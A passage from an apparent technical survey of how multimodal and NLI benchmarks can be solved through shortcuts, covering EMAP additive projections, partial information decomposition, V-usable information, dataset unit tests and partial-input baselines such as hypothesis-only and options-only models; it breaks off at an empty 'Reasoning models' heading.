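A GNN could also compute this. The one-layer network in the previous section adds up each node's features multiplied by its degree, which is all the comparison requires. Averaging over neighbours still gives well-connected nodes more weight, so pooling can't fully explain why every GNN failed on the PageRank version. Running the degree comparison and retraining the GNNs with the copies kept together would show how much of the failure came from the split.

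## Does the label depend on the two sources jointly, or on each separately?

A benchmark can require both sources without requiring a model to relate them. For example, in Griffith and Koch's four-value label, A sets one half of the label and B sets the other. XOR, by contrast, does require a model to relate its two bits. Single-source baselines fall short of the full score on both datasets, so distinguishing the datasets requires other measurements.

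### Additive and interactive models

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of a text t and an image v additive if its score can be written as

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

and interactive if it can't. With several classes, there is one such score for each class. In an additive model, an image contributes the same amount whatever text comes with it. Each of the two parts can be any function, including a deep network, but they meet only in the final sum. The simplest additive model is a linear one that takes both sets of features side by side.

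When each source is a single bit, there are sixteen possible labelling rules, and additive models can fit all of them except XOR and its opposite. They can fit AND, for example, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The model gives one point for each 1 and answers "1" if the total is two. With more bits, the share of rules that additive models can fit soon shrinks. When each source had three bits, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical rules and found none that an additive model fits perfectly.

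### How EMAP removes interactions from a model

Researchers often compare an interactive model with an additive one and credit any lead to interactions. But the interactive model may win because it makes better use of the text alone. Hessel and Lee instead start from one trained model and compute the additive model closest to it. They call this empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP, and it has four steps:

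1. Take N test items and run the model on all N × N pairings of a text with an image, including those that don't occur in the dataset.
2. Average each text's scores over all the images, and each image's scores over all the texts.
3. For each original item, predict the text's mean plus the image's mean minus the mean of all N² scores.
4. Evaluate these predictions with the benchmark's usual metric and compare the result with the model's own.

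In symbols, the prediction for item i is

EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the term should be subtracted, as it is in the paper's algorithm. A model that always outputs 1 is already additive, so its projection should also be 1, and subtracting the last term gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller total squared difference from the model's scores over the N² pairings. Most of the computation is in running the model, which takes 250,000 runs for a test set of 500 items. For larger test sets, they suggest averaging over random samples of about 500 items.

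Suppose a model computes AND perfectly on data where the four pairs of bits are equally common. Its mean output is 0 when A is 0 and 0.5 when A is 1, the same holds for B, and the overall mean is 0.25. EMAP therefore gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 when both bits are 1, 0.25 when only one of them is, and −0.25 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, all four answers are still right. For XOR, every mean is 0.5, so EMAP gives 0.5 for every pair and its accuracy is no better than chance.

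### What trained models lost

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data where the label depends on an interaction between the two inputs. Each item consisted of two random vectors, and the label was whether their dot product was positive. A neural network scored 99.0%, while its EMAP projection scored 53.8%, close to the 50% of random guessing. A linear model scored 52.8% with or without the projection.

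They then tested VQA 2.0 and GQA, two datasets of questions about images whose designers had balanced them so that the question alone would not give away the answer. LXMERT, a transformer that processes text and image together, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.4% and 18.1%, respectively.

The other seven tasks came from social media and were not balanced. Three use Instagram posts, with labels for the author's intent and for how the picture and caption relate. The other four involve predicting how far a tweet's text and image overlap, which of two Reddit posts was more popular, and, in two datasets, whether a tweet is positive or negative. The metrics differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

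| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, overlap | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, popularity | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, about 600 posts | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

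Only the overlap task showed a noticeable loss, of 2.4 points. The last row shows why comparing two models can mislead. The interactive model there, a support vector machine that can multiply features together, beat the linear model by almost five points, but its score fell by only 0.2 points when the projection removed interactions between text and image. The extra flexibility must have helped mostly within the text or within the image.

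On all the tasks except overlap, the model and its EMAP gave the same label for more than 95% of items on average. Retraining the model with a new random seed gave 96% agreement, so removing the interactions changed about as many labels as changing the seed did.

A high EMAP score shows that some additive function reaches that score on these test items, but a low score doesn't rule out a more accurate additive function. EMAP is the additive function closest to one model's outputs, which may not be the most accurate one. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT's EMAP scored 40.5%, but a model given only the question gets 44.3% on the full test set. The averages also include pairings unlike anything in training, such as a question about a banana with a photograph of an airport, and a model's outputs on these may be fairly arbitrary.

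Hessel and Lee leave open the possibility that the seven tasks contain useful interactions. Models may need more training data to find them, or better one-source components. The overlap task suggests that interactions can have a real but small effect. EMAP is hard to apply to graphs, because pairing one graph's features with another graph's links requires a rule for which node gets which features, and the graphs may differ in size.

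### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) describes the dataset itself, without reference to any model. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about the label Y. PID splits the information that two sources carry about the label into four parts that are never negative: R is redundant (available from either source), U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source, and S is synergistic (available only from both together). The parts must satisfy three consistency equations:

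I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

Subtracting the third from the first gives I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S, which *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) states for images and text. The information about Y that one source adds to the other is its unique part plus the synergy.

For two of the toy datasets, the equations are enough to find all four terms. When A and B are both copies of the label, each carries 1 bit about it and together they carry 1 bit, so R = 1 and the other terms are 0. In XOR, each carries 0 bits and together they carry 1, so S = 1. But three equations can't determine four unknowns in general, as Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*.

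For AND, the equations don't determine R and S. The label is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If A is 0, the label is certainly 0, and if A is 1, both labels are equally likely, so the average uncertainty left after seeing A is 0.5 bits. Each source therefore carries 0.311 bits about the label, and both together carry all 0.811. The equations allow R = 0.311 with S = 0.5, R = 0 with S = 0.189, and everything in between. Someone might well prefer R = 0 because A and B are independent coin flips.

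Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, settle the matter with a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues:

S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min over q of I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

Here p is the real distribution of the data, and q ranges over all distributions in which each source separately has the same relation to the label as in p, but the sources may be paired differently. Synergy is the information that depends on how the sources are paired in p, and the other three parts follow from the consistency equations.

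For AND, the minimum can be found by hand. In the real data, the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) have the label 0, and each makes up a quarter of the items. One choice of q replaces these with (0,0) in half of all items and (1,1) in a quarter, all still labelled 0, and leaves the remaining quarter as (1,1) with the label 1. A is still 0 in two-thirds of the items labelled 0 and 1 in all those labelled 1, and the same is true of B. But A and B are now always equal, so together they provide only the 0.311 bits that each provides alone. No q can go lower, because two sources always provide at least as much information as one. Hence S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5, R = 0.311, and neither source has any unique information.

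Every single-source baseline would score exactly the same on the rearranged data as on the real data, although the two datasets differ by half a bit of synergy. Even adding unlabelled examples of how the sources are paired does not generally make synergy recoverable. Researchers have proved upper and lower bounds for that case, according to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026). The survey also notes that the four values depend on the choice of redundancy measure, so PID results from different studies are comparable only if they define redundancy the same way.

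### Accuracy, EMAP and synergy on the same data

The next table puts the measures side by side. The EMAP column assumes a model that solves the dataset perfectly.

| Dataset | Always one answer | Best from one source | EMAP | R | U₁ and U₂ (each) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two halves of a four-value label | 25% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
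| XOR | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Judged by accuracy, AND looks like XOR, because a model with one source does no better than one that always answers 0. When A is 0, the label is always 0, and when A is 1, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Answering 0 is at least as good as answering 1 in both cases, so accuracy misses the 0.311 bits of information that A gives about the label. A researcher who saw both single-source baselines do no better than a constant answer might conclude that the task needs a model that captures interactions between the sources, but adding up two scores, one from each source, is enough.

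Synergy can mislead in the same way. More than half of AND's information is synergistic, yet an additive classifier loses no accuracy, because its sum only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, not reproduce the rule exactly. A high S therefore doesn't rule out a simpler model, and anyone checking for one should train a good additive model or run EMAP. A dataset like the one with two halves can also require both sources for a perfect score while having no synergy.

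### Estimating the four parts on real data

Calculating this exactly requires knowing the probability of every combination of values, which nobody knows for photographs or sentences. Liang and colleagues built two estimators. CVX sorts each source's values into bins or clusters and solves the minimisation exactly, which is feasible for up to about a hundred values per source. BATCH handles continuous data by training neural networks to represent q on small batches of items. Both gave the right values for AND, OR and XOR.

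CVX and BATCH were much less accurate on artificial high-dimensional data. In one dataset, the label depended on a hidden part of each source, and Liang and colleagues gave the true values as 0.56 bits of synergy and no other information. CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and BATCH 0.15, and both also reported some redundancy. Part of the gap may come from the reference value, which treats all the information as synergistic because the label is computed from both sources. AND's label is also computed from both sources, yet 0.311 of its 0.811 bits are redundant.

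Estimates based on raw counts can also show synergy where none exists. Suppose A and B each fall into 100 clusters, the label is a coin flip unrelated to either, and there are 5,000 items. About 60% of the items will be the only one with their combination of clusters, and in the raw counts, a lone item's combination fully determines its label. The estimated joint information is nearly 0.8 bits, although the true value is 0. Each source alone appears to carry only about 0.014 bits, so almost all of the error is counted as synergy.

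Liang and colleagues applied CVX to clustered features from VQA 2.0 and found that 4.92 of 6.58 bits, or 75%, were synergy. For CLEVR, a dataset of questions about artificial scenes, the share was 83%. People who rated a sample of items also considered synergy dominant in both datasets. But Zhao and colleagues, using a newer method called Flow-PID, estimated the synergy in VQA 2.0 at 0.76 bits, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. Although the two groups prepared the data differently and both describe the synergy as high, the number of bits clearly can't be taken at face value.

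Flow-PID uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can be run backwards, so they lose no information. The flows transform each source and the label so that their distribution is close to Gaussian, which makes the minimisation much easier. On the artificial dataset with a nominal 0.56 bits of synergy, Flow-PID estimated 0.30, twice BATCH's estimate. On four other artificial datasets with exactly known answers, it always ranked the four parts correctly but underestimated them. In the largest, with sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, it estimated 0.25 bits of synergy when the true value was 0.57.

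A more basic problem is that Flow-PID gives an impossible result on UR-FUNNY, a real dataset whose labels record whether a video clip is humorous. It reports 1.22 bits of unique information in the text when compared with the audio, but a label with two values can't contain more than 1 bit. This is probably because Flow-PID was designed for continuous labels. A model can reach 75% accuracy on two balanced classes with as little as 0.19 bits, so low totals can be consistent with that accuracy. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless regard Flow-PID's larger totals as an advantage over BATCH, whose totals are often under 0.5 bits on datasets where models exceed 75% accuracy. For classification benchmarks, Flow-PID's ranking of the four parts by size may be informative, but the amounts are not yet reliable.

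### Decomposing a model's predictions

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used BATCH to apply PID with the model's prediction in place of the correct label, for 26 models on four multiple-choice datasets. To see what a model predicts from one source, they replaced the internal representation of the other with random noise of similar scale. On MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.75) and to lose more accuracy when the image was removed (0.81). On PMC-VQA, a medical dataset, both correlations were close to 0.4, and the models relied more on information unique to the text.

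Xiu and colleagues stress that these values describe what the models do on a dataset. A model can combine sources on items that don't require it, or fail to combine them on items that do. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, studied three models that take video, sound and text. They held the text question fixed and decomposed what the video and the sound contributed to the answer. Even on questions about music videos that were meant to require both, information unique to one source, usually the video, dominated. Either the models fail to combine video and sound, or many of the questions can be answered without combining them. Decomposing the predictions can't distinguish between these explanations, but baselines trained on each source would help.

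*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence to label each item as redundant, mainly visual, mainly textual or synergistic. Its method, SRCoD, first estimates the four PID parts for each item. It then fits a statistical model of how often various vision-language models answer the item correctly with the image, the text, both or neither. A clear PID estimate shifts the result towards it, but if the estimate is ambiguous, the models' answers determine the result.

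To check these labels, people recorded, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, whether the image alone, the text alone, either one or only the combination was enough to solve it. SRCoD matched their judgements better than methods that used only PID or only the models' answers. The human labels improve on datasets whose true values nobody knows. But "synergistic" has a broader meaning here than in PID, because it covers any item that can be solved only with both sources. That would include every item in the dataset with two halves, where S is 0.

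### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary classifier would find it useless. Usable information measures what a particular family of models, V, can learn. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, build on a definition by Xu and colleagues:

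I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve when it sees X, where the loss on each item is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss when the models see an empty input and can learn only how common each label is. In practice, a researcher trains one model with X and one with empty inputs, then compares their average losses on held-out items.

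The pointwise form gives a value for each item:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the model trained with the input and g the one trained without it. If there are three equally common labels and g′ gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the item has log₂(0.9 / 0.333) ≈ 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the value is about −1.74, because the input led the model away from the right answer.

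This avoids one of the problems with the solvable sets of Faber and colleagues. A baseline that ignores its input and predicts the overall label frequencies gets a PVI of 0 on every item, including those in the most common class. An arbitrary rule that a network relearns in every run is still a problem for single items, because it gives some of them positive values and others negative ones, but the average of these values on held-out data should not be above 0.

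Whether a second source adds anything to the first is a matter of conditional usable information:

I_V(X₂ → Y | X₁) = H_V(Y | X₁) − H_V(Y | X₁, X₂)

On a graph benchmark, with features as X₁ and links as X₂, the information that links add to features is the average held-out loss of the best feature-only model minus that of the best model that uses both. For AND, the second input adds 0.5 bits to the first, although the best model given only one input is no more accurate than a constant answer.

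Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT to measure usable information in SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, and reported averages for each class. Across the three classes, the full input averages about 1.19 bits, the hypothesis alone 0.57 and the premise alone almost exactly 0. The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits when combined with the hypothesis, though it provides almost none alone. If the PID equations held for usable information, all 0.62 bits would be synergy, because the premise would have no redundant or unique part. The equations hold exactly only for unrestricted models, so this is an approximation. It suggests that slightly more than half of SNLI's usable information requires reading the two sentences together, even though a model given only the hypothesis gets 69% of the items right.

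### When the model family decides the result

I_V(X₂ → Y | X₁) can be positive even when the second source contains nothing new. Suppose A and B are both copies of the label, but A is encrypted. B then adds a full bit for ordinary models, although the two sources are redundant under PID. A baseline that makes poor use of its source similarly inflates what the second source seems to add. On Amazon Computers, the links would have seemed to add far more with the badly tuned MLP than they did after Katsman and colleagues tuned it.

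A negative result also depends on the model family V. If V contains only additive models, B adds nothing to A in XOR. The definition also requires that models in V be able to ignore an input, which guarantees that extra information never hurts. The original GCN can't ignore a node's neighbours, so it can do worse than an MLP. Any GNN used here should have separate weights for the node itself, though training may still fail to find a solution that ignores useless links.

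Overfitting can also distort the estimates. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on held-out items declined only slightly from its peak, but estimated usable information fell to its lowest level. On many items, the models gave the right label a lower probability before they started to misclassify them. Training has to stop when held-out loss is lowest, and that loss has to be measured on data that the final estimate does not use.

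Pointwise V-information (PVI) values are fairly stable when a dataset has plenty of usable information. On SNLI, they correlated above 0.85 between random seeds and above 0.80 between models. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with less usable information, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. Some of the lowest values on CoLA belonged to sentences that Ethayarajh and colleagues considered mislabelled, so a low PVI by itself does not mean that an item requires a more advanced ability.

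### Unit tests for datasets

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes unit tests for datasets, like the small automatic checks software developers write to test that a piece of code does what it should. Each test compares an estimate of usable information with a small tolerance, usually 0.01 bits. The tests use five quantities, each of which gives two opposite tests. In the table, X is the whole input, Φ is the part under examination and Φ′ is the rest.

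| Quantity | Test passes if above the tolerance | Test passes if below it |
|---|---|---|
| I_V(X → Y) | Viability | Unviability |
| I_V(Φ → Y) | Applicability | Inapplicability |
| I_V(Φ′ → Y) | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity |
| I_V(X → Y given Φ) | Insufficiency | Sufficiency |
| I_V(X → Y given Φ′) | Necessity | Redundancy |

For a graph benchmark, Φ could be the features and Φ′ the links. A dataset that needs both should pass the insufficiency test, because the features alone are not enough, and the necessity test, because the links alone are not enough either. The dataset with two copies fails both tests. AND, XOR and the dataset with two halves all pass both, so the checklist can show that each source adds something, but not that the model has to use an interaction between them.

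Zhang and colleagues tested whether the words shared by premise and hypothesis in SNLI carry information about the label, which ideally they should not. With the language model T5, the shared words carried 0.289 of 0.969 bits, and the inapplicability test failed. In a hate speech detection dataset, they found that a list of offensive words carried 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. The insufficiency test passed at a tolerance of 0.01 but would have failed at 0.1. It is sensible for the result of a test on a graded quantity to depend on the tolerance, but researchers should therefore choose the tolerance before they see the result.

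The figures for hate speech also show how much the model family matters. Zhang and colleagues used DistilGPT2 and found that offensive words accounted for 87% of the usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues, using BERT and a list of 50 words, had found 0.490 out of 0.724 bits, or 68%. Both groups conclude that the dataset depends too much on a few words, but the share left for anything subtler is 13% in the first study and 32% in the second.

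A tolerance of 0.01 bits is probably too strict for most benchmarks. In a dataset of preferences between pairs of Reddit comments, Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.117 bits for the full text, 0.066 for the difference in length, and 0.069 for what the text adds to that difference. Since the text determines the lengths, the last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 0.135. The discrepancy of 0.018 bits is almost twice the tolerance. T5 may make better use of the length when it is written out, or the training runs may have differed.

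Small test sets make this worse. If pointwise values have a standard deviation of 1 bit, reducing the standard error of their average to 0.01 bits takes 10,000 items. A tenth of the PROTEINS dataset is about 112 graphs, which would give a standard error of 0.09 bits. A test set of that size is enough to detect that a source adds a quarter of a bit, but not to confirm that it adds nothing. Repeating the estimate over many splits and reporting a confidence interval with each verdict would help.

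## What does a baseline's success or failure prove?

The measures in the previous section need large test sets and careful training, so most researchers still judge a dataset by the accuracy of a partial-input baseline. Since 2018, researchers have debated what that accuracy proves, mostly for text benchmarks.

### Hypotheses without premises

The three labels in natural language inference are entailment (the hypothesis is true), contradiction (it is false) and neutral (it could be either). Poliak and colleagues (2018) scored 69.0% on SNLI with a hypothesis-only model. The same year, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0% with fastText, a much simpler classifier that only registers which words and word pairs occur, also given only the hypothesis. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more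 varied text, fastText got 53.9% and 52.3%. Always giving the most common label scores about 35% on all three test sets.

SNLI's crowdworkers, who wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise (usually a photo caption), seem to have fallen into habits that saved time.

| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
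| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | Add a plausible detail or a purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene, or describe someone as asleep |

SNLI's premises are captions that mostly describe people doing things, and sleeping contradicts almost any activity. In Poliak and colleagues' word counts, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to crowdworkers, which included a worked example about two dogs running through a field with the short entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors."

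Language models leave similar traces in the hypotheses they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. BERT scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own test items.

### When a baseline fails

A baseline can fail because it is weak. On four of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tried, their hypothesis-only model scored exactly the same as always guessing the most common label. Those four datasets are the smallest, with at most about 10,000 items each, while the other six have at least 25,000. The model may have had too few examples to find patterns that exist.

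DPR, the smallest dataset, is a good candidate. Each premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the hypothesis replaces it with a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A reader can guess that this noun is wrong without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues note that this design should favour a hypothesis-only model, but theirs scored 49.95%, when random guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

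Even the best possible baseline can miss a trivial pattern, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed with two altered versions of SNLI. For the first, they copied every item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees three identical inputs with three different labels and can't beat one in three. A model with the full input gets everything right by reading the answer. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so the second version hides the label from both baselines. Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

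| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, a single code word leaves all three labels equally likely. A model that sees both words needs only to memorise nine pairs, and it never has to understand a sentence. (If the original sentences stay in place, a hypothesis-only model can still use SNLI's ordinary shortcuts, but it can't use the code.)

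The construction is a three-valued version of XOR. If the premise words are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the hypothesis words likewise, the label depends only on the difference modulo 3. Neither word alone carries information about the label, but together they carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, all of it synergy. An EMAP projection of a perfect model would fall to chance. The dataset would therefore also score highly on tests that detect interactions, because they measure whether the label depends on both sources jointly, and a lookup table can capture that dependence as well as reasoning can.

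Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with the full input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model now correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because children who face a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling.

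Feng and colleagues argue that the gain is an artifact because the noun looks useless to people. This argument fits the camera example better than their other one, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Trains can be toys, so the noun is a sensible, if weak, reason to lean towards entailment. Some of the 4.5-point gain may therefore come from legitimate use of the premise. Asking people to label the same items from the hypothesis and one noun would give a better idea of how much.

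Gururangan and colleagues report another pattern that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect. In 8.8% of entailed items, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other items. With three classes of about equal size, a program that answered "entailment" for every such item would be right on roughly 96% of them. It would also accept "the man bit the dog" as following from "the dog bit the man". The rule applies to only about 3% of SNLI, but it requires comparing both sentences and takes no account of their meaning.

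A low baseline is hardest to interpret when the full-input model does badly too. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset that people wrote in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model. RoBERTa, trained on this data, scored 71.3% on the first round with the full input and 51.0% with the hypothesis alone. The two scores were 43.3% and 42.6% on the second round, and 43.0% and 41.5% on the third. The paper rules out poor training data, since the same training gave about 86% on MultiNLI, and concludes that the test items are very hard. That is plausible, but wrong labels would also produce low scores. If people or later models did well on these rounds, that would show the items are hard rather than mislabeled, just as successful GNNs showed that PATTERN was learnable.

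### When a baseline succeeds

Poliak and colleagues' model did better than guessing the most common label on six datasets, but not always for reasons that count against the data. On SPR, whose hypotheses attribute properties to participants in an event, it scored 86.6%, above the best published full-input result of 80.6%. Many of these hypotheses are easy to judge from general knowledge, whatever the premise: "Experts were sentient" is probably true, and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Such items don't test inference from a premise, but a model that gets them right has learned something about the world.

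FN+, a paraphrase dataset, is different. Its hypotheses come from swapping one word of a sentence for another, which can produce strings like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the baseline's correct answers and found that 88% of the hypotheses it had labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had labelled not entailed. So the model could do well by spotting bad grammar. Finding this difference required looking at the items, because the two baseline scores alone would not have revealed it.

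Whether a full-input model uses the shortcut is a separate question, and the first evidence on it can be interpreted in two ways. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items into those that fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone and those it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

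Even a model that uses both sentences would do better when the wording of the hypothesis happens to point to the right answer. A model that merely reproduced fastText's answers would score 0% on the items fastText got wrong, but DIIN got almost three-quarters of them right. Overall, DIIN scored 86.5%, about 16 points more than BERT scored from the hypothesis alone, so it must have used the premises on many items, though perhaps partly through patterns like shared words.

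Changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis is a more direct test. Srikanth and Rudinger made such edits in 2022, and RoBERTa's predictions mostly followed the new context. Half of the edits were to SNLI items and half were to a related two-label task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

To check whether the edits had added words that gave the new label away, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a full-input word-counting model on the same edits. It scored 16% on the SNLI items and 24.3% on the others, well below guessing, so the edits had not added such words. The scores are low partly because the items were chosen from those that either this model or the partial-input one got right before the edit. They still show how a model scores when it keeps its old answers.

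RoBERTa's low score on edits from neutral to entailment is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since there were at least 50 edits of each kind and it scored more than 30 points higher on every other kind. The writing habits may explain the low score. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long and full of added detail, and a premise must support every detail to entail the hypothesis. On these items, the old cue in the hypothesis may have influenced RoBERTa more than the new evidence in the premise.

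Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they warn that a full-input model might be ignoring the context but can't establish that it does. Their own test shows that RoBERTa can use context to override a shortcut. It gives much less evidence of how often RoBERTa does so on ordinary test items, because the edits often made the new label very clear, as with the girl riding through the Sahara.

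### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many benchmarks for large language models are multiple-choice tests, where a partial-input baseline can be given the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model scored higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that score. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote its wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which answer is right.

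They tested three explanations:

- **Memorisation.** They showed the question with four blank options, with four copies of the right answer, or with no options at all, and asked for the letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. Scores rose above the baseline just once, and barely. This rules out memorised letters better than it rules out memorised answers.
- **Single options.** They had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models must have gained something from comparing them.
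- **Guessing the question.** They asked the models to write a question that would fit the options and then to answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this did about as well as answering from the options directly.

The third explanation started a dispute. If the options are three non-renewable resources and a renewable one, a model might pick the odd one out, which is a shortcut, or it might work out that the question is about renewable energy and answer it, which uses knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Balepur and colleagues checked 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 had guessed a question and then chosen the right option on ARC. The guessed question was answerable in 43 of them, and about 18 of those 43 (42%) had the same meaning as the original. LLaMA-2 therefore does sometimes work out the question, but not often enough to explain most of the successes.

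Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat all success from the options alone as a shortcut. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question, then tested it on other items from the same benchmark. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that now has two options per question, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options scores 10%, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without this training. The 18-point gain suggests that the model learned patterns in how the wrong answers were written, since training on other items can't reveal the hidden question. However, the training may also make the model better at guessing what a question is about.

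Chandak and colleagues describe these scores as a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. The scores first need to be corrected for guessing. If a model can solve a share s of the items without the question and guesses among k options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. An accuracy of 83% with two options therefore gives s = 66%, and 41% with ten options gives s = 34%. Chandak and colleagues also concede that a model given the question might not use the shortcut, which is the same point Srikanth and Rudinger made about premises.

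*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) tries to count only the harmful cases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item from the options alone, then guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

The 6% seems too low an estimate of how much of TruthfulQA shortcuts can solve. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a result by Turner and Kurzeja, who got almost 80% on TruthfulQA with a decision tree that never reads the question. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, and it does not infer questions. The *BenchMarker* rule also doesn't show how a model found its answer. If the options are all statements about what happens to swallowed watermelon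 seeds, anyone can guess the question, even someone who picked the answer for its length, so a matching guess shows only that the options reveal the question.

Much of the dispute comes from treating a fact about the dataset as a fact about the model. Both sides agree that a model can often choose the right answer from the options alone. Whether that is harmful depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that infers the question from the options and then answers it has shown some knowledge of science, but not that it could answer without options, which chatbot users seldom supply.

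### Reasoning models

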